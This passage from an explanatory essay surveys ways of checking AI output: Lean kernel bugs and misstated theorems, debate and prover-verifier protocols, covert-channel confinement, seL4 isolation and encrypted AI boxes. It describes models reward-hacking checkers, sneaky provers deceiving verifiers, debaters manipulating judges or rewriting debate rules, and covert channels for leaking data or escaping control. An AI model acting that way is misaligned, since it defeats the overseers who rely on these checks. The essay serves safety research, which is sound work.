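A runtime fault like the one in the last row had appeared earlier. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and restores files, and proved in Lean that, for files under a gigabyte, restoring a compressed file always gives back the original. The To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes setting a Claude agent to attack the program without telling it that the code came with proofs. The agent ran about 105 million tests over a weekend.

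It found no memory errors in the verified code, but an unverified part that reads the archive's header could crash the program by trying to allocate an absurd amount of memory. It also found an error in Lean's runtime that could make a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. Every proof about a Lean program's behaviour assumes that the runtime is correct, so the error lay in the trusted computing base and no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it.

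The official kernel also runs on this runtime, so the fault that Selsam reported in September could lead to a proof of False. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

Another fault let a false result appear as proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It traces the flaw to a function that extracts part of a text, and says that the kernel was not at fault. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 mention a mismatch between what this function did when it ran and how Lean's logic defined it.

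### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it receives. Xena's example is a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n \ge 3$ then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts the definition as a well-formed statement.

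That error is harmless, since a false statement has no valid proof. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $20 - 500 = 0$. Suppose a family wants an AI agent to prove, before each payment, that the balance minus the payment is at least 0. If they write the rule with natural numbers, the agent can prove it for a payment of 500 euros from a balance of 20. A kernel will accept the proof, because the statement is true.

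Comparator can't catch this mistake if the user makes it in the challenge file. It also gives weaker protection when the user leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. In an example from its documentation, the challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and the user hopes for the answer "true" or "false". The prover can reply with the Riemann Hypothesis, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore recommends a further check, by a person if necessary, on every solution of this type.

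An expert can read a two-line statement in a minute, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Xena, a recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, just to state the problem. The company Axiom has announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI systems. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

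That is reasonable evidence against some errors. If a definition left one of the 26 groups out of the list, the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if the definition of "simple group" were so strict that only the easy cases met it, the theorem would be true and much easier to prove. An honest developer would probably notice this mistake, but a hostile prover that wrote both the definitions and the proof would have an incentive to choose the overly strict definition.

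Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the accompanying paper, without any error or deception. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers from one of its models, and 290 theorems came with Lean code. Xena estimates that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume the check covered the main result.

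Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a related complaint about a result OpenAI announced in September on whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down after a finite time. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof, so checking the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

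A mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the Lean statement is right and the kernel is sound, the theorem is true even if the written argument is nonsense. The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to learn why the theorem is true, or who relies on an intermediate claim in the text. The general result also concerns all possible prose. A person who writes a short formal statement from scratch has nothing to translate, although they can still choose the wrong statement.

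De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the community had rechecked the Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they built themselves. That makes a kernel bug a less likely explanation for the result. According to the article, mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question, and no checker can settle that.

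### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

Lean's developers have responded to the bugs partly by adding kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 15 October 2026) reports that Lean comes with four kernels besides the official one. A single command can now export a project and recheck it with all of them in a sandbox. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

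The Lean FRO tests kernels on a public collection of valid and invalid proofs. On the Lean Kernel Arena results page *sonanoda*, an experimental kernel rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. Such tests catch old mistakes when they reappear, and the collection now includes the Collatz exploit. But they can't show that a kernel will reject an invalid proof that nobody has thought of yet.

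A proof about the kernel itself can do this. Candle, which Kumar helped write, is a checker for HOL, a simpler logic than Lean's, and has a machine-checked proof that covers its compiled machine code. For Lean, Mario Carneiro has been working on Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, together with a proof that it follows Lean's rules. In July the proof didn't yet cover nested types. Lean4Lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had modelled that part on the official code. De Moura thinks completing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he expected it to be complete within a few months.

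A newer kernel, con-leche, already has a consistency proof. It shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False unless the underlying set theory is inconsistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, with fewer instructions than the official kernel needs.

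Claude wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's plan gave AI no part in writing the proof checker. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in that kernel. Anyone can also check the proof with nanoda, but that would not catch a false proof that exploits a bug in both kernels, like the one they shared in September.

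The consistency proof doesn't cover the runtime or the compiler that translates con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to contain the same bugs as Lean's.

The size of proofs and libraries is now a problem for all the extra kernels. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has over 50 million. Some users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels does not scale to such sizes. The largest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, are therefore the hardest to check with several kernels.

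### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256, payable to charity, on whether an AI-written false proof will get past both Comparator and human experts within a year. A proof qualifies only if it claims a notable result, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and they take at least 48 hours to discover that it exploits a bug or subtly misstates the theorem.

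AI companies want to train models on tasks that a machine can grade, and Lean supplies an endless number of them. Models trained this way often learn to exploit grading mistakes. If training rewards anything the checker accepts, it will reward a false proof that exploits a kernel bug as much as a real proof. OpenAI's models have found bugs in Lean, but it is unclear whether someone asked them to look or they were cheating on a task. Attackers can also target the hardware, for example by disturbing a memory chip until stored bits flip.

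The other specialist, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, agrees that more kernel bugs will turn up and that AI will try to use them. This specialist is confident because such tricks easily fail when people examine them in a different way. For example, if someone writes out the faulty declaration in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A file that subverts Lean during the build needs unusual commands that reviewers can search for. Exported proofs can't run code, so experts can safely take one apart in a fresh copy of Lean. The specialist thinks the hardest cases would be a small exploit buried in a huge proof or a misleading definition in the trusted statement.

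The Collatz episode supports the second specialist, since reviewers could tell that the proof relied on a trick. But the bet concerns proofs that attract experts because they claim something remarkable. In the proposals for provable AI safety, a checker would approve large numbers of ordinary programs and actions, and nobody would spend two days on each one. A false proof that a payment program is safe could pass the kernel and go into use without any expert seeing it, even if an expert would have spotted the trick within an hour.

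## What changes when the verifier is a person or a neural network?

Lean can check a proof about prime numbers but not whether a contract protects a tenant, because nobody has written that claim as a formal statement. People can often judge such claims, at least in small pieces, so researchers have put a person or a neural network in the verifier's place.

The older protocols don't carry over directly. At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point, which it can do because it has the formula. A tenant can tell whether a lease clause is fair, but has no formula for that judgement. Complexity theorists call this kind of judgement an oracle, meaning a source of answers that can be queried but not inspected. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when computations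 can consult an oracle. One way round this is to use two provers who argue against each other.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AI models and a human judge. Each model answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both models to win this zero-sum game. The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

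One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and she has to split that one too.

| Alice's two counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| 1–32 has 11, 33–64 has 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–48 has 4, 49–64 has 4 | 49–64 |
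| 49–56 has 2, 57–64 has 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–52 has 1, 53–56 has 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–50 has 0, 51–52 has 1 | 51–52 |
| 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

The judge checks that each pair adds up to the disputed count, and then that 51 is 3 × 17. For numbers up to $2^{60}$, more than a billion billion, the debate would take 60 splits.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly and make polynomially many statements, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. In the earlier game with 100 variables, the question is whether the first player can force a win. Alice and Bob play the game, and the judge sees who won. If the first player has a winning strategy, a perfect Alice will use it.

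Shamir's protocol covers the same problems with one prover, but debate needs no random numbers or polynomials, and the judge's decisions can come from an oracle. However, the judge depends on Bob to find the false count, and accepts 19 if he can't find it or has agreed to let Alice win. Debaters must not cooperate, but they may hear everything the other says, whereas the two provers in Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol must not communicate.

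*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that whenever debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to look at only a small part of the transcript, and the size of that part grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only four or six pixels in all.

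| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater who argues in words can make things up.

### The honest debater's workload

Playing a debate perfectly may take more computation than any real model can do, so an honest debater could lose by running out of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that the honest side can win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

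In one version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Suppose Alice has checked a contract in 10,000 steps. If they are all correct, whichever one Bob names will pass. If her conclusion is wrong, at least one step is also wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the steps himself. In general, if a person could settle a question by checking an argument of $T$ steps, each debater does roughly $T \log T$ steps of work, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times however large $T$ is. The protocol also lets the judge question fresh copies of the debaters that haven't seen the debate.

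Human judgement is an oracle in this theorem, so whatever people answer counts as the truth. If people consistently misread a clause, the debate will reliably reproduce the misreading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

One version of debate allows for human judges who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob, her opponent, challenges the estimate, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice loses if the result is too far from three quarters. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

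The size of the poll grows with $K^2$, where $K$ limits how far the final answer can shift when people's answers to individual questions shift slightly. It does not grow with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, Alice's estimate must be within 1/600 of the poll result, and the poll takes about 20 million judgements. A practical version would need a wider tolerance and would give a weaker guarantee.

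$K$ can also be large. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. If the chance that a reader approves each clause falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them pass falls from 100 to 37 percent. $K$ is then more than 600 and $K^2$ more than 360,000, so it would take less work to have people read all 1,000 clauses.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

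Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so the splitting method from the primes example is attractive. But that method has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments.

Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both can quickly test that the number is composite, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. He has to pick a range at random, and will probably lose.

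Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error.

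If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and a zero chance that all ten are true, so Alice's main claim fails. The subclaim she pursues is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about one point.

Honest arguments also have to survive Bob's doubts, so they need to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. A number $\rho$ measures how much errors can grow. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. If 50 of those 200 are wrong, the majority disappears. Now suppose each of the 200 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and exactly 50 are wrong every time. The majority then always disappears, so a 1/4 chance of error in each study becomes a certain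 error in the conclusion, and $\rho$ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 100.

The theorem covers a debate with $d$ levels of splitting. If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim herself, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward over all questions to

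$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as we like if Bob does more computation. Alice therefore can't gain by lying, even with an unstable argument. The cost of instability falls on honest debaters, who may be unable to win with a true claim if every argument they can find for it is unstable.

With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 4$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/1,024 per debate, and the final round can be worth as much as 1. Developers would need hundreds of debates to get a useful training signal. They would need about 10,000 in the older kind of debate, with ten subclaims at each level and Bob choosing at random.

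The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee is also an average, so Alice may still win with a lie on a particular question. The original 2025 version had an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision. The revision leaves systematic mistakes by human judges as an open problem.

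### One prover and a random sample

Debate works only if the two models are about equally capable and one of them tells the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle, because the result may depend on all of the oracle's answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers change.

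In one of their protocols, the prover predicts a person's answer to every question in the task and commits to the answers with a hash tree. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ of the questions at random and checks the committed answers against a person's. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, that means 40 questions, whether the task contains a thousand or a million. A prover with more than 5 percent of the answers wrong passes this check at most 13 percent of the time. With 160 questions, it passes less than once in 3,000 attempts. Like Kilian's protocol, this one is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

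Random samples suit questions like the one about the drug, where no single study decides the outcome. They work badly for a contract with one ruinous clause among 1,000, because a sample of 40 clauses would miss it 96 percent of the time. A capable opponent in a debate would point to that clause. The verifier also needs a description of the task that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to break down this way.

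### Training a network to check

Another approach is to train the verifier as well. Cem Anil and three colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In such a game, one network tries to persuade another of a particular answer, right or wrong, while the second tries to reach the right answer. The game has the desired outcomes when the verifier settles on a method first and the prover then responds with its best attack. Soundness is defined in the same order, with the verifier's program fixed before we consider every possible prover.

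Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a version of this with OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. One model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that did. In the main experiment, training the verifier model had taken about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. Each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

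Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as the original model's and were right more often, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce it, which leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check.

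A learned verifier has much weaker soundness than sum-check. In the sum-check example, the limit of 2/101 applies even to strategies that nobody has thought of. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness for learned verifiers covers only provers from the same family of models, and they tested only three kinds of attack, each with a limited amount of training. After the first round, none of the attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but two could still beat verifiers a thousandth of its size until the fourth round. The researchers say that their tests are far from complete and that they have no simple way to tell whether a verifier can withstand every sneaky prover.

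The verifier's size also matters. Training was unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Training also required correct answers to grade both networks, and nobody has those answers for many of the claims that people want an AI to justify.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) brings earlier games of this kind into one framework, proposes several new ones, and reports experiments on telling graphs apart and on using language models to validate code. The graph protocol described earlier has a proven limit on how often a cheating prover succeeds, but a network that learns its own way of questioning the prover does not.

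Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024, avoid this loss by training only the prover. People write the verifier, and the model learns to prove each answer to it. For example, a model might output 7 as the largest number that divides both 1,001 and 357, with the numbers 5 and −14 as proof. The verifier checks that 7 divides both, and that $5 \times 1001 - 14 \times 357 = 7$. Any number that divides both 1,001 and 357 must therefore divide 7, so it can't be larger than 7.

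No prover can get a false answer past this check, however its developers trained it. Training affects only completeness, which is whether the model can prove its answer when that answer is correct. The model may fail to do so, especially when the question is unusual. As Chen and colleagues note, the method is for computations that already have interactive proofs, so it wouldn't help the tenant.

### Messages that persuade

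A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, and flattery or threats can't make a well-written one accept a false proof. But a person who reads an argument may change their mind because it sounds confident or appeals to something they already believe. This breaks the condition that reading the message cannot alter the verifier. In the buffer overflow example, a programmer could fix the problem by checking the message's length, but there is no such simple fix for a person. Neural networks have a similar weakness. People keep finding inputs that make language models behave in ways they were trained not to, and a prover could put such text in its argument.

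Kirchner and colleagues found signs that this kind of deception can transfer from models to people. As the sneaky prover trained against small verifiers, its mistakes became subtler. For example, it might translate a word problem into the wrong equation and then do everything else correctly. People with 45 seconds per solution caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds, although nobody had trained the prover to fool people. The results with people came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Still, much more capable models now exist, and real provers might train directly on human reactions.

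A debate lets an opponent point out such tricks, but evidence that this is enough is mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, models trained only to be persuasive still helped non-expert judges. The positive results came mainly from questions about a story, where the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. A dishonest debater could choose misleading quotations but not invent them, as with the pixels in the digits experiment.

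Irving and colleagues discussed several of these dangers in 2018. They suggested keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take many statements and the other debater would have a chance to object. They acknowledged that this may fail if the first successful manipulation frees the AI from control. A debater might even break into the software that runs the debate and change the rules so that both sides always win, which would leave the other debater no reason to report it.

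Asking more people doesn't necessarily help either. An argument that most people fall for may fool every reviewer, just as one false proof passed two Lean kernels. In Zhang and Sedoc's 2025 model of people questioning a language model, the verifier is ideal and the rounds are independent. A follow-up, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. It distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover strategy from those that only limit the average error over a set of tasks.

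### Questions a judge can settle

It is harder for a persuasive liar to mislead the judge of a debate when the debate ends with a narrow question that the judge can answer reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that proposes a large change to a company's software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, and the second replies that the software uses a different version of a library from the one in the documentation. The judge then only has to look up which version the company has installed.

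The judge may not need to understand the subject. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters agree that a mathematical object A is the "left adjoint" of an object B, that there is only one B, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint. If one debater then denies that there is only one A, a judge who has never heard of left adjoints can still see the mistake. Irving and colleagues are unsure how well people would do this in practice, particularly if a statement seemed logical but had a flaw that the other debater missed.

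Some of the narrow questions could also go to a proof checker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. In the tenant's case, a program could check how the contract calculates the rent, and the tenant could read clause 14 to see whether it lets the landlord enter without notice. But whether a rent increase is "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, and the more persuasive debater may win that dispute even if it is wrong.

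## Can an AI system be confined to sending a message?

Lean's kernel and the judge of a debate protect people only from false claims, not from anything else a prover does while it prepares its argument. Preventing that requires running the prover so that it can't affect or inform anything except through its permitted output. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, called this the confinement problem more than fifty years ago.

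### How programs leak

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The program may return wrong results or pass the data to its owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves none. Proof systems can deal with wrong results, but preventing leaks requires confinement.

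Lampson takes it for granted that the computer can stop the service from opening files it has no right to use. The service can still get data out in several ways:

- It remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
- It writes the data to a permanent or temporary file that its owner can read.
- It sends a message to another program that its owner controls.
- It encodes the data in the bill, which its owner has to see.
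- It opens and closes a file that its owner's program keeps trying to open.
- It varies how hard the computer is working, and its owner's program measures the effect.

The open-file trick works because many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service opens the file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the file. With two more files, one to announce each bit and one to acknowledge it, the programs can pass any amount of data, even though the service never writes anything.

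Noise slows a signal sent through the computer's workload but doesn't block it. If the owner's program reads each bit correctly only 51 percent of the time, the service can repeat the bit 24,000 times and the owner can take the majority reading, which brings the chance of an error below one in a thousand. Lampson points out that some encoding will work however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

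According to Lampson, a confined program cannot leak anything if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. This rule is impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

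He proposes that the customer fix the bill and the workload in advance. The customer works out the price from a published tariff, and the operating system holds the service to an agreed pattern of activity by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. A customer who finds this too wasteful can accept a small leak and limit its rate. At one bit per second, a service could leak a 128-bit cryptographic key in about two minutes, while a terabyte of an AI model's weights would take about 250,000 years. A rate limit therefore protects large secrets well but short ones poorly.

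### What the seL4 proofs cover

The team behind seL4, the small verified kernel mentioned earlier, used a proof to look for channels, which Lampson's designers had to do by hand. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe a kernel that divides a computer into partitions, each with its own memory and programs, under a policy that lists which partitions may inform which others. They assume that all programs in all partitions are hostile, cooperate with one another and know the code of the whole system.

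Suppose the policy does not let partition A inform partition B, and two runs of the computer start identical except for A's private data. If B finds the same values in its own memory and registers throughout both runs, it can't learn anything about that data. Murray and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the kernel's C code has a property of this kind. An earlier proof had shown that a running program can change only what its permissions allow. The new work took about 51 person-months.

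The proof uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object, such as a shared area of memory, when the last permission to use it disappears. A partition that gave up its permission could detect whether another partition still held one, so the other partition could send a bit by keeping or giving up its permission. The team closed this channel by requiring the system to store a spare copy of each such permission where no program can reach it, so no partition ever holds the last one.

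These results could be used to prove part of the message-only assumption. A host could put an untrusted prover in one partition and a proof checker in another, and let information flow only from the prover to the checker. The results would then show that the prover can't rewrite the checker or read its memory.

They would not show that the prover learns nothing about the checker, because the formal model of the machine leaves out fine timing. A partition can make a system call just before its turn ends, which delays the start of the next partition, and the length of the delay can carry information. Programs in different partitions also share the processor's cache, which Spectre attacks exploit. Murray and colleagues list remedies, such as emptying the cache at every switch, but all of them slow the computer. They argue that on ordinary modern hardware the best one can do is reduce the rate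 at which timing channels leak. *Time Protection* (2018) also distinguishes timing channels from storage channels, which it says can in principle be removed completely, and cites the seL4 proof as a case where this was done. The seL4 group's project page, Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, leaves timing channels to a separate project.

The proof also assumes that the computer is physically secure and has one processor, and that devices can't read or write its memory directly. Graphics processors, which run large AI models, normally access memory directly. If engineers moved seL4 to a chip with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed. For now, seL4 is better suited to running the checker, on its own machine, than to running the AI.

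### Running the AI under encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Paul Christiano, 2010) proposed using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer can't leak the data because it never handles the data in readable form.

A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of 101 and add a small number, even for 0 and odd for 1. Then 712, which is $7 \times 101 + 5$, is an encryption of 1, and so is 508, which is $5 \times 101 + 3$. Anyone who knows the secret can divide by 101 and see whether the remainder is odd. Someone who doesn't know it can still calculate:

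- $712 + 508 = 1{,}220$, with remainder 8. This is even, so it encrypts 0, the answer to "are the two bits different?"
- $712 \times 508 = 361{,}696$, with remainder 15. This is odd, so it encrypts 1, the answer to "are both bits 1?"

Any computation of fixed length can be built from these two operations, so a computer can run a whole program this way, using much larger numbers for security. But the remainders grow with each multiplication. If we multiply again by an encryption of 1 with remainder 7, the remainder should be 105, but dividing by 101 leaves 4, which wrongly decrypts to 0. Craig Gentry solved this in 2009 with a way to shrink the remainders without decrypting anything.

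Christiano's scheme, applied to a question with a checkable answer, works as follows:

1. Encrypt the AI's program and all its data, and keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run it.
2. Run the AI in encrypted form for a fixed time, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. Destroy the AI, and run a checker on the answer, still in encrypted form.
4. Decrypt a single bit, which gives the checker's verdict.
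5. Decrypt the answer only if the verdict is "accept".

If the task were to factor 8633, the checker would multiply two encrypted numbers and compare the product with 8633. Nobody would see the factors, 89 and 97, until they had passed the check.

The guarantee follows from the security of the encryption. If the AI's thinking had a detectable effect on the world, such as a pattern in the computer's heat or radio emissions, an observer could tell an encrypted run of this AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program of the same length, which would break the encryption. The scheme therefore blocks every covert channel at once, whereas Lampson's operating system had to block them one by one. As in an argument system, the protection holds only against limited computing power.

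Using the key for the final decryption may give off a faint signal that a sufficiently powerful AI could use. For the "exceptionally paranoid", Christiano suggests quantum computers or destroying the key as protection. The AI also keeps some influence through its choice of answer. If the checker accepts the factors 89 and 97 in either order, the AI can send one extra bit by choosing the order, which the checker can prevent by requiring the smaller factor first. If a question has 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI can send ten bits by choosing among them.

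Christiano's own example was much more ambitious. He wanted the hostile AI to hand over the design of a friendly one, and he thought the weak point was the test for friendliness, not the encryption. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would know how to verify a design from a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, though he accepted that formally defining friendliness might be as hard as the original problem.

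### What the encryption costs

*FHE Can't Save Us*, an essay first posted in 2024, estimates that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and concludes that the box will not arrive in time to matter. But it also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes 9 seconds instead of nanoseconds, which is a slowdown in the billions, far above that range. The essay assumes, too, that computing time doubles with each extra step that has to run in sequence. Gentry's method avoids this, since the time for each operation need not depend on the length of the computation.

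Measurements on language models are a better guide. *MOAI* (2026) tested BERT, a 2018 model that analyses text but doesn't write it. An encrypted input of up to 128 tokens took 2.36 minutes on a graphics processor, averaged over 256 inputs. Without encryption it takes a few milliseconds, so encryption makes it tens of thousands of times slower. *Cachemir* (2026) tests encrypted text generation on models up to Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a complete system for the same model. The leading commercial models are far larger.

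MOAI encrypts a customer's text and leaves the model's weights readable, whereas Christiano's box encrypts the AI itself, which takes more computation. In one part of *MOAI*, multiplying encrypted numbers by readable weights takes 37 seconds on an ordinary processor, and multiplying encrypted numbers by each other takes 40 seconds, even though there are 18 times as many multiplications of the first kind. In Christiano's box, every multiplication by a weight would be of the second, slower kind. Training also has to happen inside the box if the AI could be dangerous before training ends.

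*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a July 2026 reply to Christiano, proposes splitting the data among several computers instead, which is called secure multi-party computation. To hide the number 40, give one computer 73 and another 68, which add up to 40 modulo 101. Each number alone is random and reveals nothing. The computers then calculate on their shares, exchanging further random-looking numbers when they multiply. According to the reply, this is much faster than homomorphic encryption and needs no assumption about anyone's computing power.

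This approach assumes instead that the computers don't pool their shares. That is a form of the fourth condition, that separate provers can't communicate, but it applies to the computers' operators instead of the provers. It is easier to meet if the computers belong to organisations that distrust one another. Splitting the key in the same way would also answer an objection in *FHE Can't Save Us*, that whoever holds the only key decides when a very powerful AI may act.

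### Proving the layer between the AI and the world

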